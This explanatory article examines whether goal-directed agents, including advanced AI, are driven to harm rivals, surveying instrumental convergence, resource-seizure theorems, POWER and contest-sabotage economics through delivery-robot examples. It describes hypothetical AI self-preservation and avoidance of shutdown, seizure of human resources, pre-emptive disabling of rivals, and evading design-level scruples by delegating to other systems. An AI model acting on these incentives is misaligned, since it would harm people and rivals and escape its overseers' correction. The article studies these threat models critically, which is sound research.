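# Competition among goal-directed systems and the incentive to harm rivals

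## What the claim says

A goal-directed system is anything that chooses its actions for their outcomes, such as an animal looking for food, a firm looking for customers or a program that plans delivery routes. When several such systems depend on the same limited resources, each can do better by getting more for itself or by leaving the others with less. The claim is that leaving the others with less is often easier, so a capable system will rob, disable or shut out its rivals as a step towards its own goal, even if harming them is not one of its goals.

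Writers on AI safety usually arrive at this claim from instrumental convergence, the broader idea that many different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Bostrom (2012) named the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*, building on Omohundro's (2008) argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, and both count acquiring resources among those steps. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the broader idea as it applies to power, but warns that it may predict little because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. Even if an agent benefits from having more resources, it takes further argument to show that it benefits from others having less.

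### Goals, resources and payoffs

Suppose two fleets of delivery robots, A and B, work from one warehouse and share one charging station. The station supplies twelve hours of charging a day, and each fleet uses six. An hour of charging is enough for ten deliveries, so each fleet delivers sixty parcels a day.

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Fleet A's final goal is delivered parcels, and charging is an instrumental goal. The same thing can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. For example, an agent whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi need not value its own survival for its own sake, but on Bostrom's account it would still have a reason to keep running.

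An optimiser is a system that chooses whatever scores highest on some objective, or one that an outside process has shaped to do so. A's planning software is an optimiser if it compares schedules and picks the one with the most deliveries. A fleet that doesn't compare schedules is also an optimiser if its owner has spent years keeping the schedules that worked and dropping the rest.

An instrument is anything an agent uses to reach its goals, such as the station, the robots, the code for the warehouse door, or the money for repairs. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use "resource" about as broadly in their mathematical model of an agent that gathers and spends resources. They count technology as a resource too, since it lets the agent turn some resources into others.

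Some instruments are rival resources, meaning one agent's use makes them unavailable to others. An hour at the charging station is rival. Two fleets that shared only a street map would have nothing to compete for, because both could use it at the same time.

The split of the station's twelve fixed hours is zero-sum, meaning that one fleet's gain always equals the other's loss. The deliveries need not be zero-sum, so B's loss is not necessarily A's gain just because both fleets need the station. If B's robots got twelve deliveries out of an hour and A's only ten, moving an hour from A to B would add two deliveries to the total, and B could pay A for the hour and still come out ahead. The fleets could also pool their money for a second station.

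Much then depends on how each fleet earns its reward. An absolute payoff depends only on what an agent itself obtains, as when the warehouse owner pays A by the parcel. A relative payoff depends on how an agent does compared with others, as when the owner renews the contract of whichever fleet delivered more. The simplest relative payoff for A is its deliveries minus B's. B's payoff is then its deliveries minus A's, and the two always add up to zero, so no joint project can raise both. Even a second station that doubled everyone's deliveries would leave both payoffs at zero.

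### Four ways to gain from a rival's loss

Seizure is taking a rival's resource for one's own use. Suppose A pushes B's robots out of the queue for three hours a day, using robot time that could have made five deliveries. A gains thirty deliveries, loses five, and ends the day with 85 to B's 30. Under an absolute payoff, seizure benefits A only if A can use what it takes. If only sixty parcels a day arrive for A to deliver, three more hours of charging gain it nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attach the same condition, that extra resources have value as long as the agent's best possible plan contains an action that needs them. (They use "seizing" for any increase in the agent's own resources, so it covers digging in an empty field as well as robbing a neighbour.) Seizure also has to be better than the alternatives, and in their model an agent trades as long as trading brings in more than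 taking.

Deprivation is destroying, disabling or locking away a rival's instrument without gaining the use of it. Suppose A breaks half of the connectors that fit B's robots, again giving up five deliveries to do so, and B can then use only three of its six hours. If the station reserves six hours for B regardless, three of them go to waste. B falls to 30 deliveries and A to 55, so under an absolute payoff A gains nothing in return for the five deliveries it gave up. If the station serves whoever turns up, A's robots take the idle hours and A reaches 85, the same as if it had seized them. Deprivation therefore benefits an agent with an absolute payoff only if the rival's share becomes available to it or the rival was a danger.

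The wasted hours fit what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "null action", one that yields the agent no new resources. Such an action has no instrumental value elsewhere, so it can matter only if the agent cares about the place where it happens. An agent with a relative payoff does care, in that sense, about what happens at its rival's end of the station.

*The Energy Society* (2026) simulates agents that earn energy by doing jobs. In one experiment, an agent could spend 10 energy to make a job worth nothing to anyone who attempted it. This option was close to pure deprivation, because the agent could benefit only indirectly, if rivals ran out of energy and left more jobs for the rest. Only one agent used it, four times, and in only one of the settings. That is weak evidence of restraint, because an agent that counts only its own energy has little reason to use energy to ruin a job it might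 have taken itself.

Pre-emption is disabling a rival now because it may do harm later. The attacker need not take any resource from the rival, and its gain can be absolute. Suppose A's planner estimates a one in ten chance that B will lock A out of the station for a month. A would lose 1,800 deliveries in a lockout, so the expected loss is 180, and an attack that removes the danger is worthwhile if it uses up only 100 deliveries. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected loss is 90 and the same attack is not worthwhile. The calculation depends on an estimate of what B might do, and a mistaken estimate can lead to an attack as easily as a correct one. It also assumes that B cannot hit back and that A has no way to protect itself at a smaller loss, such as a spare generator. The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares does not represent this case well, since it treats other agents as part of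 the surroundings and assumes the agent can somehow predict their responses.

The remaining way for A to gain is to improve its rank. If A's payoff depends on its performance relative to B's, A benefits when B loses deliveries, even if A receives nothing and B was never a threat. Relative payoffs are the usual setting for what economists call sabotage in a contest. A contest is a situation in which agents spend effort to win a prize or a share of it, and sabotage is spending effort or resources to lower a competitor's performance.

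The table compares A's options except pre-emption, whose benefit would come later, if at all. It includes a peaceful use of the same effort, in which A spends five deliveries' worth of robot time finding better routes and gains ten deliveries from them.

| What fleet A does | A's deliveries | B's deliveries | A's gain if its payoff is absolute | A's gain if its payoff is relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
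| Nothing | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds better routes | 65 | 60 | +5 | +5 |
| Takes three of B's hours | 85 | 30 | +25 | +55 |
| Breaks B's connectors; the hours go to waste | 55 | 30 | −5 | +25 |
| Breaks B's connectors; the hours go to A | 85 | 30 | +25 | +55 |

Payoffs can also lie between the two extremes. Let A's payoff be its own deliveries minus *k* times B's, so that *k* = 0 is purely absolute and *k* = 1 purely relative. A hostile act then brings A a gain of

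*s* + *kd* + *pL* − *c*

where *s* is what A gets to use as a result, *d* is what B loses, *p* is how far the act lowers the chance of an attack by B, *L* is what that attack would cost A, and *c* is the cost of the act, reprisals included. Seizure works through *s*, pre-emption through *pL* and rank through *kd*. Deprivation has no term of its own and has to borrow one of these. The claim also says that harm is *efficient*, so the total must beat the best peaceful use of the same effort. In the case of the wasted hours that means 30*k* − 5 has to exceed 5, and it does once *k* is above one third. A does not need a purely relative payoff for sabotage to beat better routes, only a payoff in which three parcels fewer for B count for more than one parcel more for A.

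A could break the connector for any of these purposes, and the act would look the same from the outside. The difference appears if the owner gives B a working station of its own the next morning. If A's goal was only to get the hours, it has lost nothing, because B's shortage was a by-product of taking them. If its goal was a better rank, it is back where it started, and if it was guarding against a lockout, it faces the same danger again. Plentiful resources therefore remove the motive for seizure but can leave the other motives in place.

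### What the claim leaves out

The claim does not involve malice. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot that would try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety", which describes indifference. Spite, which means harming another at a net loss to oneself, falls outside the claim because the claim covers only harm that benefits the system causing it. The damage can look the same either way, so you have to know A's payoff to tell which it is. When A breaks the connectors and the hours go to waste, that is spite (or a blunder) if A's payoff is absolute, and sound play if it is relative.

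The claim covers only some of the ways a group of agents can go wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, that is supposed to keep them competing. If A and B agreed to work slowly and charge the warehouse double, that would be collusion, which is close to the opposite of what the claim describes. The claim is about conflicts in which one agent gains from another's loss. It doesn't cover two fleets that wear out a shared battery by overusing it, because although they are in conflict, neither gains from the other's loss.

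The claim also does not cover a single system with no competitors. Bostrom calls a superintelligent agent without significant rivals a singleton, and he makes his case for unlimited resource acquisition with a singleton in mind. He notes that a singleton would lack the reasons for developing technology that come from arms races. For agents that may have powerful competitors, which are the subject of the claim here, he says that strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways nobody yet fully understands, and that these may amount to important qualifications.

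### Where people disagree

Most of the artificial agents in this debate are either reinforcement learning agents or language-model agents, and the payoffs of the second kind are harder to identify. A reinforcement learning agent is trained by trying actions and repeating those that bring reward, so whoever writes the reward decides whether it is absolute or relative. A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools or a simulated body over many steps. Its aims come from both its training and its instructions, and there may be no formula to inspect.

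Four positions compete over when harm to rivals follows.

- Harm by default: almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to take what others hold and to remove those who might interfere, unless its makers build in a reason not to. This is the line that runs from Omohundro and Bostrom.
- Harm when the payoffs reward it: the goal matters less than the rules of the contest, and fleets paid by the parcel at a station with reserved hours will leave each other's connectors alone.
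- Settlement between capable rivals: fighting wastes resources that the parties could have divided, so agents able to foresee the waste will strike a deal, except where a commitment problem, the inability of agents to bind themselves to a deal that all would prefer to fighting, stands in the way.
- Harm produced by selection: if the owner scraps the fleet with fewer deliveries each month and copies the software of the other, habits that hurt rivals will spread even though no fleet ever planned to hurt anyone.

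## The case that rivals are harmed by default

Holders of the default view argue that an agent will tend to harm its rivals whenever it picks the actions that best serve its goal and those rivals hold useful things, even if its payoff doesn't depend on doing better than them.

### From resources to rivals

Omohundro uses the word "drives" to mean tendencies that an advanced system will have "unless explicitly counteracted". One well-behaved agent therefore does not refute him, since its makers may have counteracted its drives.

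In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on his paper, Omohundro (2009) applies the argument to any goal-directed system, whatever software it runs on. He expects such systems to come ever closer to maximising expected utility, which is the average value an agent puts on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, partly because they face competition. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will use up their money travelling in circles, and others can profit from steering them round. Rivals can exploit inconsistencies like this, so a system able to rewrite its own code has reason to remove them before anyone finds them.

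The next consideration is resources, which Omohundro lists as space, time, free energy and matter. An agent that is indifferent to whoever holds these resources would treat other agents as stores of useful material and harm them as a side effect. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that has a reason to rob banks because money would buy it chess books and tutors. The text adds that a system does better to acquire resources early, partly because it can use them for longer and partly because whoever comes first can keep others from using them. Other agents therefore matter to the system even when they own nothing, because they might get to a resource first.

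The last step in the argument is that an agent that wants a resource has reason to treat its owner as a threat. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to solve a mathematics problem. It would have a use for the resources people depend on, and it would recognise that people don't want it to take them, which makes people "a threat to be mitigated however possible". Omohundro's argument about self-protection supports this step, since a chess robot can't play chess once someone has switched it off. An agent that plans to take a resource can expect the owner to resist, so it gains from disabling the owner beforehand. It would have less to fear if it didn't plan to take anyone's property.

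Omohundro's talk also describes how an agent could develop something like spite. Agents normally have reason to protect their goals from change, but he credits Carl Shulman with an exception. An agent in a conflict might change its goals so that it values retribution, even when it loses more than it gains by retaliating, and then let its opponents see this. The threat becomes credible and may deter them. If deterrence fails, the agent will harm others at a net loss to itself, although it had sound reasons for changing its goals.

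Each of these steps gives an agent *a* reason to harm others. It is much harder to settle in words how that reason compares with what the agent would lose by harming them, or with its other aims, and several researchers have tried to do this with mathematics.

### What the formal model proves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide a model universe into regions. In each region the agent can take actions, some of which need resources and some of which yield them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally, and a rival or the whole human race may live in such a region.

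The central idea is the "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that brings in new resources without permanently using any up. Three theorems follow from it.

- Suppose a cheap lunch in some region fits alongside one of the agent's best overall plans. If the agent is indifferent to that region, at least one best plan takes resources from it.
- Suppose the resources from that region also let the agent reach a better result elsewhere than it could ever reach without them. Then *every* best plan takes resources from the region.
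- Suppose the agent does care about the region, but the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most Δ*u* to it. Every best plan still takes resources from the region if the improvement elsewhere is greater than Δ*u*.

In the warehouse, taking three of fleet B's hours left fleet A 25 deliveries better off. If A's planner also gave weight to B's side of the station, but never more than the equivalent of 20 deliveries, it would still take the hours. If that weight could reach 30 deliveries, the theorem would no longer guarantee that A takes them.

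Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the result with a toy world made of bits, each of them 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can permanently burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to a region, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, every optimal plan burns all of the region's bits except perhaps one. If the agent cares about the region, it leaves at most one 0 there and either burns the remaining bits or sets them to 1. Someone who lived in the region and liked a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it either way.

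The two authors use the model to answer critics of Omohundro. Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. They reply that an agent that can use more resources will take them from Earth as well as from elsewhere, unless stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. They find that unlikely, because a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Waser had argued that cooperation is useful for most goals. They accept this only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

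The theorems are easy to prove, as the authors point out, and the conclusion follows mostly from the assumption that the agent finds and follows the best plan, which no real system can do in a complicated world. The theorems also do not apply if the inhabitants of a region can make the agent spend so much to take their resources that there is no "cheap lunch". They establish that an indifferent agent will take resources when doing so requires few of its own and helps it achieve its goals, but not how often a capable rival's resources meet those conditions.

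### POWER

The region model assumes that the agent's goal is fixed. A measure called POWER describes how useful a position is when the goal is unknown. It is the average, over many randomly drawn goals, of the best reward an agent with each goal could obtain from that position.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction of three aisles and will learn tomorrow what its errand is and which aisles are useful for it. Each aisle has an even chance of containing what the robot needs, independently of the others. The robot scores 1 if it can enter a useful aisle and 0 if it can't. With all three aisles open, it fails only when all three are useless, which happens one time in eight, so its POWER is 7/8. If a rival parks across two of the aisles, its POWER falls to 1/2. Moving the rival would then raise the robot's average score by 3/8, even though nobody yet knows what the errand is. If the rival were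 parked where it blocked no aisles, moving it would not raise the score.

For an agent that makes a series of moves, the definition becomes

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over goals of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for the current state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward that the best course of action collects from *s* onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a reward loses with each step into the future. When γ is close to 0 only the next few moves matter, and when it is close to 1 the agent has a long planning horizon. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent gets whatever it does next, and the fraction in front converts the total into a weighted average per step.

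One version of this case comes from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the paper in detail before criticising it. Turner and colleagues proved that positions with more options tend to have more POWER, and that moves which keep options open tend to be optimal. Here "tend to" means that if any assignment of rewards is shuffled among the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the position with more options as favour the one with fewer. An agent that is switched off has only one option for ever, so most shuffled versions favour avoiding shutdown. Their claim about rivals is an unproved conjecture that agents with long horizons tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

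### When one player's POWER limits another's

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021), by Jacob Stavrianos and Turner, extends POWER to several agents. In its games, each player draws a private goal, and then all the players act at once. Each player's reward depends on its own goal and on what everyone did. A player's POWER is the reward it could expect from its best reply to the others' current strategies, averaged over the goals it might have drawn.

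Their theorem applies to constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total *C*. In such a game, the players' POWERs add up to at least *C* for any combination of strategies, and to exactly *C* if and only if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. This is because each player's best reply earns at least as much as its current strategy, and the players' current strategies earn *C* in total. The two sums are equal only when every player is already making a best reply.

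Suppose fleets A and B compete for one spare hour of charging. Each sends a robot to the north or the south door. A gets the hour if the robots choose the same door, and B gets it if they choose different doors, so the total is always one hour. If both always go north, A gets the hour and has a POWER of 1. But B's POWER is also 1, because B could win by going south, so the sum is 2. If B chooses by coin toss instead, A's POWER falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 1. If A then tosses a coin too, each has a POWER of 1/2 and the sum is 1, as the theorem requires at equilibrium.

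Stavrianos and Turner read this as supporting the idea that power becomes scarce as agents become more capable, because there are fewer mistakes to exploit. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo found it odd that, by this measure, players have more total power when they all play worse. Turner replied that the formal result may be right and the ordinary intuition wrong. Either way, a player in the example loses POWER because its opponent has improved and makes fewer mistakes it can profit from, without anyone breaking or taking anything.

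The larger limitation is the constant-sum assumption, which means that one side's gain is always the others' loss. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that something similar holds more widely, but had proved it only for this extreme case. The default view requires a result about agents with unrelated goals.

### Unrelated goals on a small grid

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, looked for such a result in 2022 with help from Simon Suo. Their *Experiments in instrumental convergence* examines whether AI systems that learn faster than people will compete with them by default. Two agents move around a grid. Agent H represents a human and Agent A a powerful AI, and their training reflects the difference in learning speed.

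1. The experimenters draw a pair of goals at random, one for each agent. A goal is a list of rewards, one for every possible pair of positions the two agents could occupy.
2. Agent H learns the best way to pursue its goal while Agent A moves about at random, as if nobody had built the AI yet.
3. The experimenters freeze what H has learned. Agent A then learns the best way to pursue its own goal against this unchanging opponent.
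4. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and calculate each agent's POWER at every pair of positions. For H, this is the reward its old habits bring in now that A is around.

The correlation between the two agents' rewards measures how well their final goals agree. The correlation between their POWERs separately measures how well their instrumental goals agree, since it shows whether positions that are useful to one agent are also useful to the other.

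When two agents on a three-by-three grid had identical goals, their POWERs matched perfectly across all 81 pairs of positions. Agent H was slightly better off with A in the central cell and itself in a corner (0.9206) than the other way round (0.9139), since A was better at pursuing the goal they shared. When the goals were unrelated, the correlation between the POWERs fell to about −0.5, and H had the most POWER when it held the centre and A was in a corner. Harris calls this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default". To measure how similar the goals had to be for this pattern to disappear, the experimenters gave the agents identical goals in some fraction of the draws and unrelated goals in the rest. The correlation between the POWERs stayed negative until the correlation between the goals reached about 0.2, although that threshold depends on this way of mixing the two cases.

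H gained from having A in a corner, but A's POWER hardly changed with H's position, apparently because A could exploit H's fixed habits from almost anywhere. On this grid, the weaker agent was the one with a reason to want its rival confined, whereas the default view is mainly about what the stronger agent will do.

The stronger agent gained such a reason in a later experiment. Harris moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells, kept their goals unrelated, and varied how far ahead they planned and whether they could occupy the same cell. The correlation between the agents' POWERs was negative in all four combinations, but stronger in some than in others.

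| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Negative; H does best at a junction with A in a dead end | Less negative; both agents do worse when they are next to each other |
| Long | Less negative than with a short horizon | More negative; A does best where it can trap H in a dead-end corridor |

A ban on sharing cells therefore reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, which both did better by keeping their distance, and increased it between far-sighted ones. With a long horizon, Agent A had its highest POWER when H was in a particular dead-end corridor and A was close enough to block the exit. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly as the experimenters lengthened the horizon. That fits the default view, on which harm to rivals comes with capability, at least where capability means planning further ahead.

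Harris describes these results as existence proofs and says they cover a small handful of the hundreds of experiments he ran. He also found that the results depend fairly strongly on how Agent A moves during H's training, before A has learned anything.

### Are the agents rivals by construction?

In these experiments, each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. As Harris explains in a note, when Agent A moves one cell, H faces a completely new set of rewards even if it stays where it is. Neither agent can therefore be neutral about where the other stands. Each prefers a particular arrangement of the two, and A can spoil H's preferred arrangement by moving.

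If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and the two could share cells, H's POWER would depend only on where H stood, and A's only on where A stood. The correlation across all 81 pairs of positions would be exactly zero, so the −0.5 comes from how the experimenters defined the goals. The trap in the maze is better evidence, since blocking a corridor is a real physical conflict. Even there, an agent that cared only about its own cell would gain little from guarding a dead end, unless H would otherwise get in its way.

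A defender can reply that many real goals do concern a shared world. If two companies have different plans for the same plot of land, each one's reward depends on what the other builds. Tarsney argues more generally that when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, power must be at least partly rivalrous, since one agent can secure its preferred outcome only if the others can't prevent it. He contrasts this with friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order, and none needs to take power from the others. He leaves open when seeking power also means disempowering others.

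The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares offers a different defence, which doesn't require a shared outcome. Its agent doesn't care what happens in a region, but strips it of resources that are useful elsewhere. So the formal work contains two separate sources of rivalry, a shared outcome and a useful stock of resources, and an agent could face either, both or neither.

In both models the other party is passive. Agent H keeps following habits it formed before A could act, so it can't retaliate, learn or offer a deal. The grids also contain only two agents, so an agent that obstructs its rival never has to share the benefit with a third. And the experimenters measured how useful positions are on average, which does not by itself show that trained agents choose to lock their opponents out.

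### Useful, but would an agent pursue it?

In his 2012 statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom argues that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad accepts that the first claim may be true but denies that the second follows. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent has several goals, and what serves one may be too damaging to the rest.

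Thorstad also questions whether the theorems about POWER reveal much about actual agents, partly because they rely on counting options. Suppose an agent can avoid being switched off by entering a large network of states that it can never leave, where all it does is count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffled goals favour going in. One could object that any sensible agent would see these states as much the same. But if so, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will value, and the argument that agents avoid being switched off also relies on that number.

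Thorstad has a related objection to arguments that shuffle a system's values. Most ways of rearranging a person's values would lead them to rob an old lady rather than help her across the street, because there are more ways to harm her than to help her. This doesn't mean that a decent person narrowly escaped becoming a robber, since values formed by upbringing and learning aren't random. Thorstad thinks the same is true of a system that learned its values from reasonably well-chosen training. He acknowledges that training goes wrong, as when an agent that was supposed to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head. But he thinks no known example comes close to a failure that would make an agent disempower humanity.

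Part of Thorstad's evidence is thin. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer to a direct question, but not what an agent would do over a long task where the harm was less obvious. Thorstad is also arguing against a more extreme conclusion than the one at issue here, since an agent might have enough scruples to leave humanity in charge and still break a competitor's connectors.

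The third theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares gives defenders of the default view their best reply, because it already allows for an agent that cares about those it might harm. In its terms, Thorstad doesn't rob banks because the utility he would lose by doing so, Δ*u*, is larger than what he would gain from the money. The disagreement is therefore about how much agents will care about their rivals. The default view requires that this concern will often be too weak to outweigh the gain from harming them, while Thorstad expects that ordinary training will usually make it strong enough.

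Defenders cite Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a more capable agent need not be a kinder one. Omohundro warns that an agent may get around a scruple against an act if it doesn't also object to the result. He imagines designers who give a system a revulsion at changing its own code, and predicts that it would build another system to do the work for it. By the same reasoning, an agent that objected only to robbing banks itself might hire someone else to do it, unless it also objected to banks being robbed.

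### How much the default view predicts

Tarsney asks what an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its goals except that it had some. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to prefer an option that lets it do everything another option would, and more. If the better option widens its choices in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it, and may give something up or accept some risk to do so. This result supports the default view, but it fits few choices, because most open some possibilities and close others.

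Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the rest will choose the first, because the second would leave a one in six chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, because it makes that outcome's probability one half instead of one third. No ranking of the options by power can predict both choices. Tarsney proves that any ranking that covers every pair of options will fail to predict agents' choices in some cases.

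Harming a rival often involves a trade-off. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. For example, a fleet that drives its competitor out of the warehouse gains charging hours but no longer has anyone to borrow a spare robot from.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive under nearly every goal, so the trade-offs mostly disappear unless the attempt has serious downsides or the agent already expects to do very well without it. Among many agents of comparable strength, no agent can hope for that much power, and seeking more carries large risks. The default view is therefore most predictive when one agent is far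 stronger than the others and least predictive when rivals are evenly matched.

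## The case that the payoffs of the contest decide

Economists who study contests treat sabotage as one more way to use effort. In their models, an agent harms a rival when that benefits it more than improving its own performance would, and otherwise leaves the rival alone. Harm is therefore a response to incentives rather than a default or a malfunction, and predicting it requires knowing how the contest awards prizes and what an agent loses by attacking.

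Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, started much of this work by studying employees whose rewards depend on how they compare with their colleagues. His definition of sabotage covers withholding useful information as well as breaking a machine. In such a model, even workers who care only about their own pay, and don't enjoy being ahead, gain when a colleague does badly if the firm promotes whoever performs best.

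### What a larger prize does

In their survey of the field, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, give a general model. A contestant expects to receive

*w* + *p*Δ*w* − *c*

where *w* is what a loser gets, Δ*w* is how much more the winner gets, *p* is the contestant's chance of winning, and *c* is the cost of everything it does, including the cost of hiding sabotage and the risk of punishment. The contestant adds sabotage until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in. Suppose one more hour of sabotage would raise a worker's chance of promotion by two percentage points. If promotion is worth an extra £10,000, that hour is worth £200 to the worker, and if promotion is worth an extra £2,000, it is worth £40.

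Lazear therefore argued that a firm where sabotage is a problem can gain by narrowing the pay gap between winners and losers. Laboratory experiments have mostly confirmed that wider gaps bring more sabotage. But a narrower gap also gives people less reason to work hard.

In the overview *Sabotage in Contests*, Amegashie (2013) analyzes a contest between two equal players. Each player's output is its own productive effort, minus the other's sabotage, plus luck, and the higher output wins. A unit of sabotage widens the gap between the two outputs as much as a unit of productive effort does, so the players have no reason to prefer either. The size of the prize determines each player's total effort, but not how the player divides it between production and sabotage. Suppose the total is 10 and each player puts 4 into sabotage. Each then produces 6, loses 4 to the other's sabotage and ends up with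 2, instead of the 10 it would have had if neither had used sabotage. Each still has an even chance of winning, so neither gains from the damage.

Sabotage may begin only when the prize is large enough. Amegashie also describes his own two-stage model from 2012, in which contestants commit no sabotage while the prize is below a certain value. Above that value, their productive effort stops growing, and further increases in the prize raise only sabotage. If real contests work like this, agents that behaved well when little was at stake could start sabotaging rivals when the stakes rose.

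### Two fleets and five

The number of rivals matters as well as the prize. Suppose the warehouse's charging station now gives out 100 hours a week and divides them among the fleets in proportion to their working robots. If fleet A has *e* robots and all the fleets together have *S*, A gets *e*/*S* of the hours. More generally, *e* is an agent's capability and *S* is the total capability of all the agents. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a larger part of a sum that already exists.

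The following calculation does not come from the literature. It is much simpler than the published models and leaves out luck, punishment and the other side's response.

Suppose a day of A's repair time can either add one robot to A's fleet or disable *k* robots belonging to one rival. Here *k* measures how destructive a day's work is, not how much A cares about its rivals' losses. There are *N* equal fleets, so *S* = *Ne*. If A spends a short time *x*, its share changes in one of two ways.

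- Improving its own fleet raises the share from *e*/*S* to (*e* + *x*)/(*S* + *x*). For small *x*, that is a gain of (*S* − *e*)/*S*² per unit of time, which equals (*N* − 1)/(*N*²*e*).
- Sabotaging one rival raises the share from *e*/*S* to *e*/(*S* − *kx*). That is a gain of *ke*/*S*² per unit of time, which equals *k*/(*N*²*e*).

The two gains differ only in their numerators, so sabotage is the better use of time if *k* is greater than *N* − 1. With two fleets, it only has to destroy more than the same effort would build. With five, it has to destroy more than four times as much. (For a whole day's work by a fleet of ten robots, the threshold is a little lower, at about 3.6 with five fleets.)

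Suppose each fleet has ten robots and *k* is 2. With two fleets, A starts with 50 hours. Adding a robot gives it 11/21 of the supply, or 52.4 hours, while disabling two of B's gives it 10/18, or 55.6 hours. With five fleets, A starts with 20 hours. Adding a robot gives it 21.6 hours, while disabling two rival robots gives it 20.8.

The attack takes 3.3 hours a week from the victim whether there are two fleets or five, but A gains less when there are five. With two fleets, A gets all of those hours. With five, the station divides them equally among the other four fleets, so A gets only a quarter, the same as each of the three fleets that took no part in the attack.

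Konrad (2000) reached the same general conclusion in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* and called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. Damage to one contestant is a public good for all the others, who benefit whether or not they contributed to it, and people tend to contribute too little to public goods. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that the argument also holds when a single winner takes the whole prize, because extra effort improves a contestant's chances against every opponent, while sabotage improves them only against its victim.

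Few experiments have tested this argument. In *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, Stäbler (2024) had people spend money on either raising their own performance or lowering their rivals' performance. People sabotaged less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. However, they also spent less on their own performance, so the decline in sabotage doesn't by itself show that they had come to prefer honest effort. People in groups of three, four and five also sabotaged more than they would have if they had only wanted to maximise their winnings. Stäbler suggests that they may have enjoyed winning or been spiteful, and he doubts that sabotage is necessarily confined to small groups.

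### Attacks on everyone, and seizure

The protection that numbers give depends on two assumptions, that an attack hits one rival and that the attacker can't use what it removes.

Suppose all the other fleets run the same software, and A finds a fault that lets it disable *k* robots in each of them with a day's work. *S* now falls by *k*(*N* − 1), so A's gain is *N* − 1 times as large as before. The *N* − 1 cancels out, and the attack is better than self-improvement whenever *k* is above 1, however many rivals there are. With five fleets and *k* = 2, A gets 10/42 of the supply, or 23.8 hours. No other fleet gains from the damage, because they are all victims. Harbring and Irlenbusch found in an experiment that the number of contestants made no difference to sabotage, which Chowdhury and Gürtler explain by the fact that each act lowered the output of all the opponents.

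If A instead captures *k* of a rival's robots and can use them all, its total rises by *k* while *S* stays the same. A's gain is *k*/*S* per unit of time, which is more than it gets from self-improvement if *k* is above (*N* − 1)/*N*. This threshold is one half with two fleets and four fifths with five. Because it never reaches 1, A would rather capture a robot than build one, even if capturing were slightly slower. With five fleets and *k* = 2, A gets 12/50 of the supply, or 24.0 hours.

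The table gives A's weekly hours after one day's work, with ten robots in each fleet and *k* = 2.

| Number of fleets | Before | Adds one robot | Disables two robots of one rival | Disables two robots of every rival | Captures two robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 21.6 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 24.0 |
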